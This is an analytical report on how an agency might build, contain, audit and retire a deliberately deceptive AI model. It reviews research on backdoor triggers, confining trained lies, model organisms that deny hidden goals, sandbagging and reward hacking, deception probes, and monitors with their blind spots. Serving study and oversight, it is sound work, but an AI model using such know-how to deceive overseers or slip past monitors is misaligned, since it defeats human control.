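Training a model on its own lies is not always a useful precaution, though it seems an easy one. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and a longer prompt that presented the lying as a game.

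| Model | Trained on its own lies | Trained on another model's lies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, original prompt | 11.6% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, longer prompt | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, longer prompt | 15.1% | 16.1% |

The precaution did work very well for GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for a class. Training with the classroom wording produced misaligned answers 8.0% of the time when another model had written the code, and 0% when GPT-4.1 had written it. This is probably because a model already assigns a higher probability to its own output, so training on that output changes the model less.

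If an agency turns to training because its preferred model refuses to lie, that model cannot generate the examples of lying needed to train it. The agency would have to use examples from another source, which usually gave worse results.

Including written reasoning in the training data may help contain the deception. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time after training on another model's lies and its reasoning, and 6.3% of the time after training on the same data without the reasoning. The reasoning probably repeats the excuse for each lie, which is that the instructions call for a wrong answer. An agency could similarly have the model write down the order and its limits before each deceptive reply.

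### Measuring narrowness

An agency that compares these methods needs a number for how well a behaviour stays in its training context. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, define one, which they call narrowness:

Δ(*s*<sub>tr</sub>) = *B*(*s*<sub>tr</sub>; *s*<sub>tr</sub>) − (1/*N*) Σ *B*(*s*<sub>o</sub>; *s*<sub>tr</sub>)

- *s*<sub>tr</sub> is the training context, here a fixed system prompt.
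- *B*(*s*; *s*<sub>tr</sub>) is the average rate of the behaviour when a model trained under *s*<sub>tr</sub> answers test questions under the prompt *s*.
- *s*<sub>o</sub> is any other test prompt, apart from those that explicitly ask for the behaviour.
- *N* is the number of those other prompts, and Σ adds up their rates.
- Δ is the narrowness, in percentage points when *B* is a percentage.

Suppose a model lies in 60% of conversations under its deception order and in an average of 5% under other prompts. Its narrowness, the difference between the two rates, is 55 points. A model that lies in 95% of conversations under the order and 40% under other prompts has the same narrowness but is far more dangerous to its owners, so an agency should ask for both rates. The average under other prompts can also be low even if the model lies often under one of them.

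Zhao and colleagues trained two small models on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, flattering users by agreeing with wrong answers, reward hacking and keeping reasoning short. They trained each model on each behaviour under 15 different prompts, which gave 120 trained models. They took the goblin idea from an incident at OpenAI, where training had rewarded creature metaphors under a nerdy persona and the habit spread to conversations where it made no sense.

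Their main finding is that a behaviour spreads more when the training context resembles the default assistant, the helpful character a model adopts without special instructions. To measure the resemblance, they ran 10,000 web texts through each untrained model under each prompt and averaged its internal activity at the last word of the input. They then calculated how far each average was from the one under the default prompt. Greater distance went with greater narrowness, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. (The paper's abstract has this relationship the wrong way round.)

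They explain this by supposing that the default character influences the model's behaviour in every context. Training under a prompt close to that character changes this shared influence, so the effects appear everywhere. Training under a prompt that evokes a very different character mostly changes behaviour under that prompt.

Some of their evidence is stronger than a correlation. They first used ordinary web text to train a model to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default, then taught it to reward hack under that prompt. The narrowness of the reward hacking fell from 18.5 points to about zero. Earlier training on other behaviours also reduced narrowness. After a model had learned to mention goblins under the default prompt, the narrowness of flattery it later learned under other prompts fell from 20.7 points to 7.4.

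For an agency, this favours training the deception under a character very unlike the normal assistant, such as a bitter supply clerk rather than a polite chatbot. If the operation requires the model to pose as a helpful chatbot, that cover makes leakage more likely. The agency would also need to know what training a contractor had already given the model, since that may affect how widely later training generalises.

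### Preserving the ordinary assistant

Zhao and colleagues also propose a remedy called persona-preserving regularisation. It adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

*L*(θ) = *L*<sub>task</sub>(θ) + E<sub>*x*</sub>[ *D*<sub>KL</sub>( *f*<sub>0</sub>(· | *s*<sub>ref</sub>, *x*) ‖ *f*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *s*<sub>ref</sub>, *x*) ) ]

- θ stands for the weights that the training adjusts.
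- *L*<sub>task</sub> is the usual loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the training replies under the training prompt.
- *x* is a user's message, and E<sub>*x*</sub> means the average over many messages.
- *f*<sub>0</sub> is the original model, which stays fixed, and *f*<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training. Each gives probabilities for possible replies, which the dot represents.
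- *s*<sub>ref</sub> is a reference prompt, in this case the default one.
- *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities departs from the first. It is zero if they are identical.

The training can therefore change what the model does under the deception order, but any change to its ordinary answers raises the loss. A simpler version, called replay, adds the original model's answers under the default prompt to the training data.

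Zhao and colleagues tested this under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt that normally lets behaviour spread widely. The table shows how often the behaviour appeared with and without replay.

| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, without replay | Training prompt, with replay | Other prompts, without replay | Other prompts, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 62.7% | 39.4% | 4.0% |
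| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% | 85.1% | 69.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% | 64.7% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 25.0% |

The penalty itself gave similar results. For goblins in Qwen3-4B, replay raised narrowness from 16.6 points to 58.7. That is a large improvement for such a simple change, but an off-context rate of 4% is still high for a system in heavy use, since it would mean 40,000 cases in a million conversations. The 4% figure is for a harmless verbal habit, and nobody has measured the equivalent rate for a model trained to deceive an enemy.

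Much lower rates could also matter, and they are hard to detect. A rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 cases in a million conversations. Inspectors who read 1,000 of those conversations at random would have a more than one-in-three chance of finding no cases.

Another experiment, in the paper's appendix on backdoors, is closer to what an agency would want. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger in the system prompt. They then asked the model general questions outside finance and counted its misaligned answers, with and without the penalty.

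| Trigger | With trigger, no penalty | With trigger, penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Other prompts, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code string | 60.7% | 61.3% | 49.3% | 4.6% |
| Specific date | 60.8% | 59.5% | 40.3% | 2.1% |
| Rare persona | 67.0% | 61.1% | 27.7% | 2.4% |
| Number string | 57.1% | 68.8% | 48.8% | 3.3% |

Without the penalty, the triggers did little to confine the behaviour. The rare persona worked best. This fits the finding about distance from the default assistant, since a string of digits doesn't suggest a different character. Adding the penalty made misaligned answers uncommon under the other prompts.

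When the trigger was present, the model still gave misaligned answers about 60% of the time on subjects outside its training. Much as in the trivia experiment, the penalty limited where the behaviour appeared but not what kind of behaviour it was. The other prompts were the default one, a generic assistant and three personas, with no near misses such as a different date or code string. Replay also mixes in harmless data, so the results of Dubiński and colleagues are a good reason to test near misses before trusting replay.

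In reinforcement learning, the method may also suppress behaviour that the developer wants to train. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a scoring system that it could cheat. Ordinary training led to cheating in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the test prompt. A version of the penalty cut this to 0.2% or less under every prompt, including the training prompt. This suits a developer who wants no cheating, but an agency that rewarded successful lies might find that the penalty stopped the model from learning to lie at all.

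Zhao and colleagues tested only fixed system prompts, but they note that context can also build up over a conversation or come from a document. For example, an analyst might paste a deceptive transcript into an ordinary chat and ask for a summary.

### Adapters, separate models and locks

Developers can put the unwanted behaviour in a removable part instead of relying on a prompt. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) do this with LoRA adapters in *Inoculation Adapters*. They first train one adapter only on examples of the unwanted behaviour. They then keep it attached and unchanged while they train a second adapter on data that contains both wanted and unwanted behaviour. Finally, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

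As with inoculation prompting, the reasoning is that the first adapter already produces the unwanted behaviour, so the second has less need to learn it. The first adapter is gone when people use the model, so it cannot act as a cue. In three tests for surprising triggers, the simplest version created none, while inoculation prompting created many. More elaborate versions kept more of the wanted skill but created some triggers. Across all nine tests, adapters offered a better compromise on average, though the margin of error was wide.

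The method also works for behaviour that a prompt cannot bring out, such as hate speech from a model that refuses to write it. But it keeps a behaviour out of the final model, so it would not by itself give an agency a deceptive model. It might help an agency train an ordinary model on records of past deceptions, so that the model learned the local slang and military routine in them without learning to lie. The agency could also keep the deceptive adapter and attach it only during operations, but Riché and colleagues did not test this.

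Using **separate models** is the simplest way to protect an agency's own staff. One copy is trained to deceive and talks only to targets. Another, without that training, writes the reports and answers analysts' questions. No prompt can trigger a behaviour that a model never learned, although the second model may still have whatever dishonesty it started with. The agency would have to run two systems and keep the deceptive model's output out of the other model's training data. The deceptive model could also still exceed its orders when talking to a target.

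A **locked capability** gives one model two levels of access. In the simplest form, the developer trains the model to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a few examples were enough to recover skills locked this way without the password. *Locket* (2025) adds that people can guess passwords or share them. It proposes that a good lock should refuse unauthorised use, leave other skills intact, withstand attempts to evade it, and support many features and users. By its assessment, no earlier password method did all four.

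El Feghali and colleagues use a key that rearranges about 5% of a model's weights. The model runs normally until an authorised user applies the key, which gives it extra abilities. In one test, a model with 180 million parameters recalled all 400 sets of invented biographical facts with the key and none without it. In other tests, a 650-million-parameter model learned Spanish, or learned to follow instructions, only in its keyed form.

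This lock could suit an agency that wants analysts and deception operators to share a model, but the evidence is still far from that use because the models tested were tiny by current standards and the abilities were harmless. A tendency to lie may not separate as cleanly as a list of facts. The developer also has to prepare the model for the key during its original training, so an agency could not add the lock to an existing model.

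For now, separate models seem the better choice wherever honest work matters. The agency could still use inoculation prompting and the penalty to reduce unauthorised behaviour when training the deceptive model, but it should not rely on them to make that model safe for briefing a commander.

### Removing the deception afterwards

An agency may want to return a deceptive model to ordinary work when an operation ends. Evan Hubinger and others found in 2024 that deception trained to appear only under certain conditions could survive later safety training, as Dubiński and colleagues recount. Starace and colleagues point out that those researchers knew what they were trying to remove, and that unplanned deception would presumably be even harder to remove.

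Later results are more encouraging but not conclusive. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training erased about 56% of the conditional behaviours planted in a small model, and a second step removed nearly all the rest. Traces of the trigger remained in the model's internal activity, and it is unclear whether they would make the behaviour easier to restore.

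Further training on ordinary good examples can also leave some misalignment in place. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 helpful and honest conversations. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt resembled its earlier coding training, the rate was about ten times that on the standard questions, though still low at 0.41%, or around 4,100 cases in a million such conversations. MacDiarmid's group found a larger gap after chat-based safety training. Misalignment disappeared in conversation, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

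*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a method that targets the leftover trigger more directly, by restoring the inoculation prompt and training the model to answer as it would without the prompt. This suits a developer who wants to remove the behaviour. An agency could use it only when retiring the model, because it relies on the trigger to turn the deception on.

Even then, an agency that has kept the original weights can usually take the simpler option of deleting the deceptive copy and going back to them, so it never has to prove that it removed the deception from the model. This works for every copy the agency still controls, but not for stolen copies.

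## Deceptive models built for testing and research

An agency that trains or buys a deceptive model will want to know when the model is lying to the agency itself. Several research groups are building detectors for this. To test a detector, they need models they already know to be deceptive, which they usually have to make themselves.

### Why testers need known liars

Testers score a deception detector by running it on examples labelled deceptive or honest, then counting the lies it misses and the honest answers it wrongly flags. If the labels are unreliable, so are both counts. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack enough examples they can label with confidence. An ordinary model's false answer could be a lie or a mistake. A model organism removes some of this doubt because the researchers know what they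 trained it to do.

Researchers who train a model to give false answers may still not know whether it is deceiving anyone. Smith and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to conclude. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum, so a detector that catches it might miss a model that plans its lies.

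In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them were lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to treat that as true, or might be repeating a trained response. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore made 13 models whose written reasoning reveals what they are hiding. One treats every user as a woman, using feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

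The researchers tested four detectors and reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. When ordinary models lied because a prompt told them to, three of the detectors had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the specially trained models, the same three scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The fourth, a language model that reads the tested model's reasoning, scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

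Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on about 153,000 transcripts, then asked model organisms about hidden goals. Each model denied a goal it had and others it did not, and a probe had to tell the lies from the honest denials. The test covered eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. On five of the eight, the probe rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest denial between 90.4% and 99.7% of the time. On a model trained to underperform at mathematics, it did so only 63% of the time.

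The remaining organism steers a company's paying customers towards a fictional supplier and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to paying customers and only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, an inspector who questions a deceptive military model in its honest setting could get a clean result that is weak evidence of how the model behaves under a deception order. The probes are also designed to detect only statements the model treats as false, not true statements that mislead.

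### Looking for planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an automated investigator could work out what, if anything, an unfamiliar model was hiding. This is harder than lie detection because the auditor is not given a statement to check.

Researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Some behaviours were fairly harmless, such as flattering the user or defending the dignity of inanimate objects. Others were more serious, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appeared in four copies, each trained in a different way. The researchers also trained every copy not to confess to its planted behaviour.

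The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each target at length, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every target with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an existing automated audit | 30.9% |
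| Chat, plus a method that pushes the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Two of these tools made the investigator perform worse. Under the honesty method, targets often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads. The investigator also relied on the audit summaries and explored less for itself.

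Success also depended heavily on what the model was hiding. With chat alone, the investigator identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users who were wrong in only 17. How the researchers had trained the model mattered too. Averaged across all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no extra tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

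A stronger investigator would probably do better, but other features of the study inflate the results. The investigator was told there was something to find, and it had ten guesses. All 56 targets had a planted behaviour, so the study can't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually.

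Two later methods depend less on the auditor happening to ask the right questions. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a suspect model on blatant examples of a behaviour while letting only a small share of the weights change. A model that already has a hidden form of the behaviour learns it more readily. The method distinguished seven of the AuditBench-style models from a clean one, though the researchers had chosen those seven because they showed their behaviour clearly. The auditor has to guess the behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. This would suit an agency that already knows it is checking whether a model lies to the agency's own staff.

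In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) also search for hidden behavior without first guessing what it is. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. One suspect model misbehaved only when users sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, and prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups of prompts. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models. The method would also struggle to find an arbitrary password that triggers hidden behavior, because no ordinary prompt resembles one. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden behavior.

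All of these results may depend on how researchers make their test models, known as model organisms. *How to train your model organism* (Szablewski and others, 2026) found that the training method has strong and unpredictable effects on what researchers see inside the model. An agency should therefore test a detector on organisms trained in much the same way as its own deceptive model. This requires building more deceptive models, which carries its own risks.

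### The Deception Research Levels

Sheshadri and colleagues released all 56 of their models so that others could test detectors on them. Haselhorst and colleagues published their code but withheld their harmful models. Each group had to decide for itself what to release, because no agreed rules cover this kind of work and the EU AI Act exempts it.

Starace and colleagues propose Deception Research Levels to fill that gap. An evaluator first checks that the system is deceptive, meaning that it intentionally leads a target to accept something false but does not itself act as though that thing were true. The evaluator then imagines that someone misuses the system or releases it without safeguards, and scores the possible harm from 1 to 4 on five dimensions.

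| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles compromised | None, or barely any | One or two, partly | Several | All five |
| Severity | Inconvenience at most | Recoverable harm | Significant, possibly lasting harm | Critical, irreversible or cascading harm |
| Reversibility | Immediate correction | Correction with effort | Difficult to reverse | Irreversible |
| Scale | Individuals | Up to a small group | A community or platform | A society, or several platforms |
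| Vulnerability of those affected | General population, no targeting | General population, in a bounded setting | May include vulnerable people | Exploits vulnerable people |

The five principles come from the AI4People ethics framework. They are doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, being just, and being explicable, which means people can understand the system and hold someone responsible for it.

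A system's level is the highest of its five scores. A system that scores 1 on four dimensions and 3 on the fifth belongs at level 3, because an average would hide the one serious risk. For cases near a boundary, Starace and colleagues suggest asking whether the deception already works on real-world material or only in a game-like setting.

Each level keeps the safeguards of the levels below and adds its own:

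| Level | Main safeguards added |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ethics approval, informed consent where people take part, a written account of the deception, and telling participants about it |
| 2 | A separate code repository with logged access, publication without the sensitive details, and a discussion of possible misuse |
| 3 | Detection and mitigation methods developed alongside the deception, a named person responsible, behaviour logs, a way to shut the system down, and outside review before publication |
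| 4 | Vetted staff, notice to the government or a regulator, an independent security audit, redacted or withheld publication, and monitoring for misuse afterwards |

The most demanding duty begins at level 3. A team that builds a deceptive capability must also work out how to detect and counter it, and if it discloses the capability, it must publish the defence too. At level 4, the defence must also meet a minimum standard of effectiveness in the audit, which Starace and colleagues don't specify. The AuditBench results show why a number is needed, since the same tool can work well on one group of models and add almost nothing on another.

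They admit that nobody yet knows how to do what the duty requires of researchers. Even so, the duty seems the best idea in the proposal, because it would stop a laboratory from leaving detection to whoever encounters the model next.

### Two cases scored

Starace and colleagues applied the levels to eight published studies. The scores for two of them show how the highest-score rule works.

| Dimension | Insecure code | Hidden lobbying |
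|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | 3 | 4 |
| Severity | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 2 | 4 |
| Scale | 1 | 4 |
| Vulnerability | 2 | 3 |
| Level | 3 | 4 |

In the insecure-code study, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write flawed programs without warning the user. Programmers can usually patch such flaws, though a security breach may expose data that nobody can make private again. The harm reaches individuals or small groups, and the most likely victims are novices who would not notice the flaw. These considerations give scores of 1 or 2. But the behaviour helps nobody, harms the user and hides the harm, so the score for ethical principles is 3. The five scores average only 2, a level that would not have required any work on detection.

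The lobbying study, by Atharvan Dogra and others, used 4,500 real bills from the US Congress. A language model wrote amendments that claimed to serve the public but secretly helped a particular company. A second model tried to identify the company, and when it succeeded, the first model reworded the amendment. Human reviewers judged 82.6% of the hidden benefits large enough to matter to the company. If such an amendment became law, it could affect a whole country, and only further legislation could undo it. The system already works on real bills, so it would need no adaptation to cause this harm. Someone else could use the published method for real lobbying, so the level is no lower even though Dogra's group presented the study as an analysis of how models mislead without lying.

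Both scores seem reasonable, but other cases expose a flaw in the scheme. Starace and colleagues write that research reaches level 4 when the mechanism is "designed or optimized to evade detection", but none of the five dimensions measures this. They gave level 3 to the "sleeper agents" of Evan Hubinger and others, even though they describe those models as choosing their behaviour to avoid detection during training. The models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained not to confess would also seem to meet the description of level 4, and that rating would have restricted access to a set of models made for testing detectors. Many of these models would rate much lower on the scoring table, because a habit of flattery does little damage.

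Researchers' judgments of their own work are another weak point. Starace and Soule built a game character that misleads players, mostly with true statements, and rated it level 2. They also say that its method "transfers directly to any persuasion context" and that no defence against it has yet been demonstrated. Direct transfer is one of their conditions for level 3, but they argue that the character itself depends too much on its game to work elsewhere. They made no similar allowance for the gap between publishing a method and using it when they rated the lobbying study. An independent evaluator might have rated the character differently, and a level 3 rating would have required Starace and Soule to develop a detector.

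### How far the comparison with biosafety goes

Starace and colleagues modelled their levels on the four biosafety levels for laboratories. Level 1 covers agents not known to cause disease in healthy adults, and level 4 covers agents that pose a high risk of untreatable, life-threatening disease. The level depends on what the agent can do, so a virus needs the same precautions whether the laboratory wants to make a vaccine or a weapon.

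That principle applies well to deceptive models, because nobody can reliably check a researcher's intentions, and those intentions don't bind the next person who uses the work. A deceptive model made to test a detector could be as effective for defrauding people as one made for fraud. The rule about the highest score also has a parallel in biosafety, where the lack of a treatment can be enough to put a biological agent in a higher class.

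Physical containment carries over much less well. A biosafety laboratory relies on sealed rooms, filtered air and protective suits, and a pathogen thief has to get a sample out and keep it alive. A thief can copy a model's weights with almost no effort and leave the original in place, so the laboratory may never notice. One of the level 3 safeguards is the ability to delete the weights "from all authorized locations", which would leave a copy anywhere else intact.

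Biologists can also measure how readily a pathogen spreads and how many infected people it kills, but deceptive power has no agreed measure. In an earlier review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, Starace and others found that 39% did not formally define deception. Chen and colleagues have a different, five-level scale for the risks of AI deception. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the science of evaluating advanced AI systems' capabilities and tendencies "nascent". A model's power to deceive also depends on its target, so the same model could be harmless to a trained analyst and dangerous to a lonely pensioner.

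For now, the levels are structured judgments. Starace and colleagues did all the scoring themselves, and nobody has tested whether other evaluators would agree. The levels would also be voluntary unless universities, funders or journals adopted them.

### Whether deception that emerges anyway justifies making more

One argument for allowing this research is that deception will appear whether or not anyone studies it. Starace and colleagues cite tests by Alexander Meinke and others in which models from several companies misled their overseers without being trained to. They also argue that deception can survive safety training. If capable models deceive anyway, a ban on building deceptive ones would deprive defenders of examples to learn from without making AI honest.

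Some evidence suggests that deception is widespread among models. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had each of 38 models play the secret leader of one side in a political game, where the other players demanded to know its allegiance. Every model lied at least once, but some played only twice, and lying was the easiest way to win. Smith and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is really trying to deceive anyone.

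Even if the claim is true, it doesn't follow that researchers should train more models to deceive. Park and colleagues warn that as AI systems become better at deception, people will find it easier to exploit them for fraud and election tampering. A model trained to keep a false story going for weeks is much more useful to a fraudster than an ordinary model that sometimes lies in a game. If deception already occurs in ordinary models, researchers can study it there. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on Chinese models that make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and Kane and colleagues tested their method on a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not.

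Natural examples can't fully replace planted ones, because testers know in advance what a planted behaviour is. Another group had to run a large search to find the prompts that brought out the Qwen model's false claims, and no search can show that a model has no other hidden behaviours.

The argument therefore justifies making some deceptive models, but only if they are no more deceptive than the test requires. Sheshadri and colleagues learned a good deal from models that flatter people or defend inanimate objects. A team that wants to build something more dangerous should have to explain why it couldn't learn what it needs from a milder model. The argument does not support operational use, so an agency that wants to deceive a foreign public can't justify doing so by saying that models lie anyway.

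### A military influence model

Suppose a defence ministry orders a model that invents local people and argues politics through them on a foreign country's social media. Starace and colleagues did not score such a system, but their criteria suggest something like this:

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | 4 | Readers can't make informed choices or find out who is responsible, and the other principles suffer too |
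| Severity | 3 | People may act on false claims about medicine, elections or safety |
| Reversibility | 3 | Corrections reach only some readers, and distrust can outlast them |
| Scale | 4 | The model can work on several platforms and address a whole population |
| Vulnerability | 3 | The readers will include people who are poorly placed to protect themselves |

This is a level 4 system. It would still be level 4 with lower scores if the ministry wanted invented people that neither humans nor algorithms can detect, as US special operations forces have requested.

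Level 4 also covers much milder military uses. A model that sends false orders to an enemy battalion may get soldiers killed, and a badly placed box of simulated phones could get civilians killed. Because death is irreversible, both would score 4 for reversibility, the same as a campaign to deceive a whole population. The levels are therefore almost no help to a ministry choosing between a lawful ruse and an operation it should refuse.

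One reason is that Starace and colleagues designed the levels for research. Their scoring omits the questions that matter most in an operation, such as whether the target is a soldier or a civilian, whether the law permits the deception, and who approved it. Heather Roff wrote in IEEE Spectrum that a framework for deceptive military AI would also need knowledge of the mission.

The scoring also does not require evaluators to measure leakage. Starace and colleagues assign level 3 to systems in which deceptive behaviour may emerge unpredictably, but an evaluator could score the influence model without checking whether it lies to the ministry's own analysts. A measure such as narrowness, along with the two rates behind it, would be an obvious addition.

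Secrecy also weakens several of the safeguards. Level 4 requires notice to the government, but here the government is the customer. A team has to publish a defence only when it discloses the capability, so a ministry that discloses nothing would never have to. It would also have a strong reason not to publish one, because a detector that works on its own model would help the enemy expose the model. The ministry could still develop the detector in secret and use it on the reports its staff receive, but that would not protect the people reading the posts.

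## Controlling who can use, steal or copy the system

An agency with a deceptive model has to stop its own staff from using it on unapproved targets and stop outsiders from getting a copy. Approval rules can help control staff but do little to stop outsiders, who can ignore them.

### One request through an approval chain

Armed forces and AI companies already use most of the parts an approval procedure for deceptive AI would need, although they designed them for other purposes.

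Suppose a military command at war wants a model to pose as a disgruntled supply clerk. The model would exchange messages with logistics officers in an enemy corps and convince them that ammunition is piling up in the north, so that the corps keeps its reserve there for three weeks.

The command starts by stating the target and the purpose, as the US Army's deception planners do and as a president does in a covert action finding. A loose phrase such as "adversary audiences" fails because it could mean almost anyone. Precise wording can also fail, since the model will talk to whoever answers. The request should therefore list the accounts the model may contact and the subjects it may lie about. Software can enforce the list of accounts fairly well, but the list of subjects is much harder to enforce. The model that Dubiński and colleagues ordered to lie only about trivia went well beyond that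 order.

Military lawyers then review the plan, as the Army requires for every deception. They usually check a fixed story, but the clerk will improvise, so they could read transcripts of trial runs in which testers push it towards unlawful replies, for example by asking whether they can safely surrender to the clerk's unit. The transcripts show only what the model did in those trials, so the lawyers are approving limits without knowing whether the model will keep to them.

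A named officer approves the operation and answers for what the model tells people. US special access programmes, which protect some of the government's most sensitive secrets, offer a way to decide who else may take part. Each person needs both a security clearance and approval for that particular programme. The approving officer is the weak point, because they usually want the operation to go ahead. In the Philippines, an order Mark Esper issued before the campaign had removed the diplomats' power to block it. Requiring a second signature from someone who gains nothing if the operation succeeds would restore some of that power.

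AI companies limit access in a similar way. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI decided to release its Astra model broadly but to limit its strongest cyber abilities at first to trusted testers. The command could likewise give most staff an ordinary model and a few vetted operators the deceptive one. But vetting doesn't reveal what an operator will do with the model a month later, and it gives no protection if somebody shares or steals an operator's password.

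The approval should also expire, in this case after three weeks. The Army's termination plans already set conditions for stopping, and a server can enforce an expiry date by rejecting the operators' passwords after that day. Renewal could become routine, so an officer who wants more time should have to show that the reserve is still in the north and that the clerk is part of the reason.

### What the logs can show

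While the operation runs, the command should log every message the clerk sends or receives. AI companies keep such records to catch misbehaviour, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an elaborate version. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its written reasoning where available, and the whole sequence of events. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

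This system looks for things a model should never do, such as stealing data or defeating safeguards. OpenAI also counts deception among the misaligned behaviours it wants to reduce. But the clerk's job is to deceive, so a lie detector would raise an alarm at nearly every message, and the operators would soon ignore it or turn it off. The monitor would instead have to compare each message with the approved falsehoods and flag any other lie. That requires judgment. If the clerk assures an officer that the road to the depot is clear of mines, for example, it may be unclear whether this is part of the approved story about ammunition.

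A log is more reliable if the deceptive model has no part in writing it. The server can record the raw messages, whereas a summary written by the model may be deceptive. Each entry can also include a short mathematical fingerprint of the previous entry. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to change all the later ones, and an auditor who has kept a recent fingerprint will notice. The log still won't contain any conversation that never passed through the server.

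Even a complete log leaves out important facts. It may record that the clerk told a captain about 4,000 shells, but not whether someone else was using the captain's account or whether the captain believed the story. The model's written reasoning is only a partial guide to why it chose those words. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged limits to its monitoring method, which relies partly on such reasoning.

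The most useful entries may be the model's reports to its own side, because auditors can check them against the conversations. If the clerk reports that an officer was convinced but the transcript shows him growing suspicious, the command has evidence of a false report without determining what the model believes. One such error might be innocent, but repeated errors that all make the clerk look successful would be hard to excuse.

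The logs need guarding too. They contain the cover story, the names of the targets and perhaps thousands of worked examples of deception, which a thief could use to train another model.

### Who audits a secret programme

In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outside organisations examine its work from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover secure on-site workspace, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

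Most of these audit measures could work inside an intelligence agency if the auditors had clearances, but the findings could not be published. That is a serious loss, because published findings let other people judge whether the auditors did their job. In a secret programme, a few officials and legislators have to make that judgement on the public's behalf. The Pentagon reports on its special access programmes to the defence committees of Congress each year. For the most closely held ones, called waived programmes, the defence secretary can restrict the information to the committees' senior members, who can ask good questions but are unlikely to be able to test a model.

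Cleared technical staff who work for an inspector general or for the legislature could do the testing. They should examine the weights in use and compare file fingerprints to make sure nobody has given them a more benign copy. They should also question the model both under its order to deceive and under an ordinary prompt, because a probe that detected one model's lies to paying customers classified almost all of the same denials to free users as honest.

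If the audit fails, it will most likely be because the programme controls the auditors' clearances, the rooms they work in and the machines they test. Auditors will find it hard to deliver bad news if the agency can shut them out at any time. Having the operation's approval lapse automatically whenever the auditors lose access would give the command a reason to let them in.

### Stopping and retiring the model

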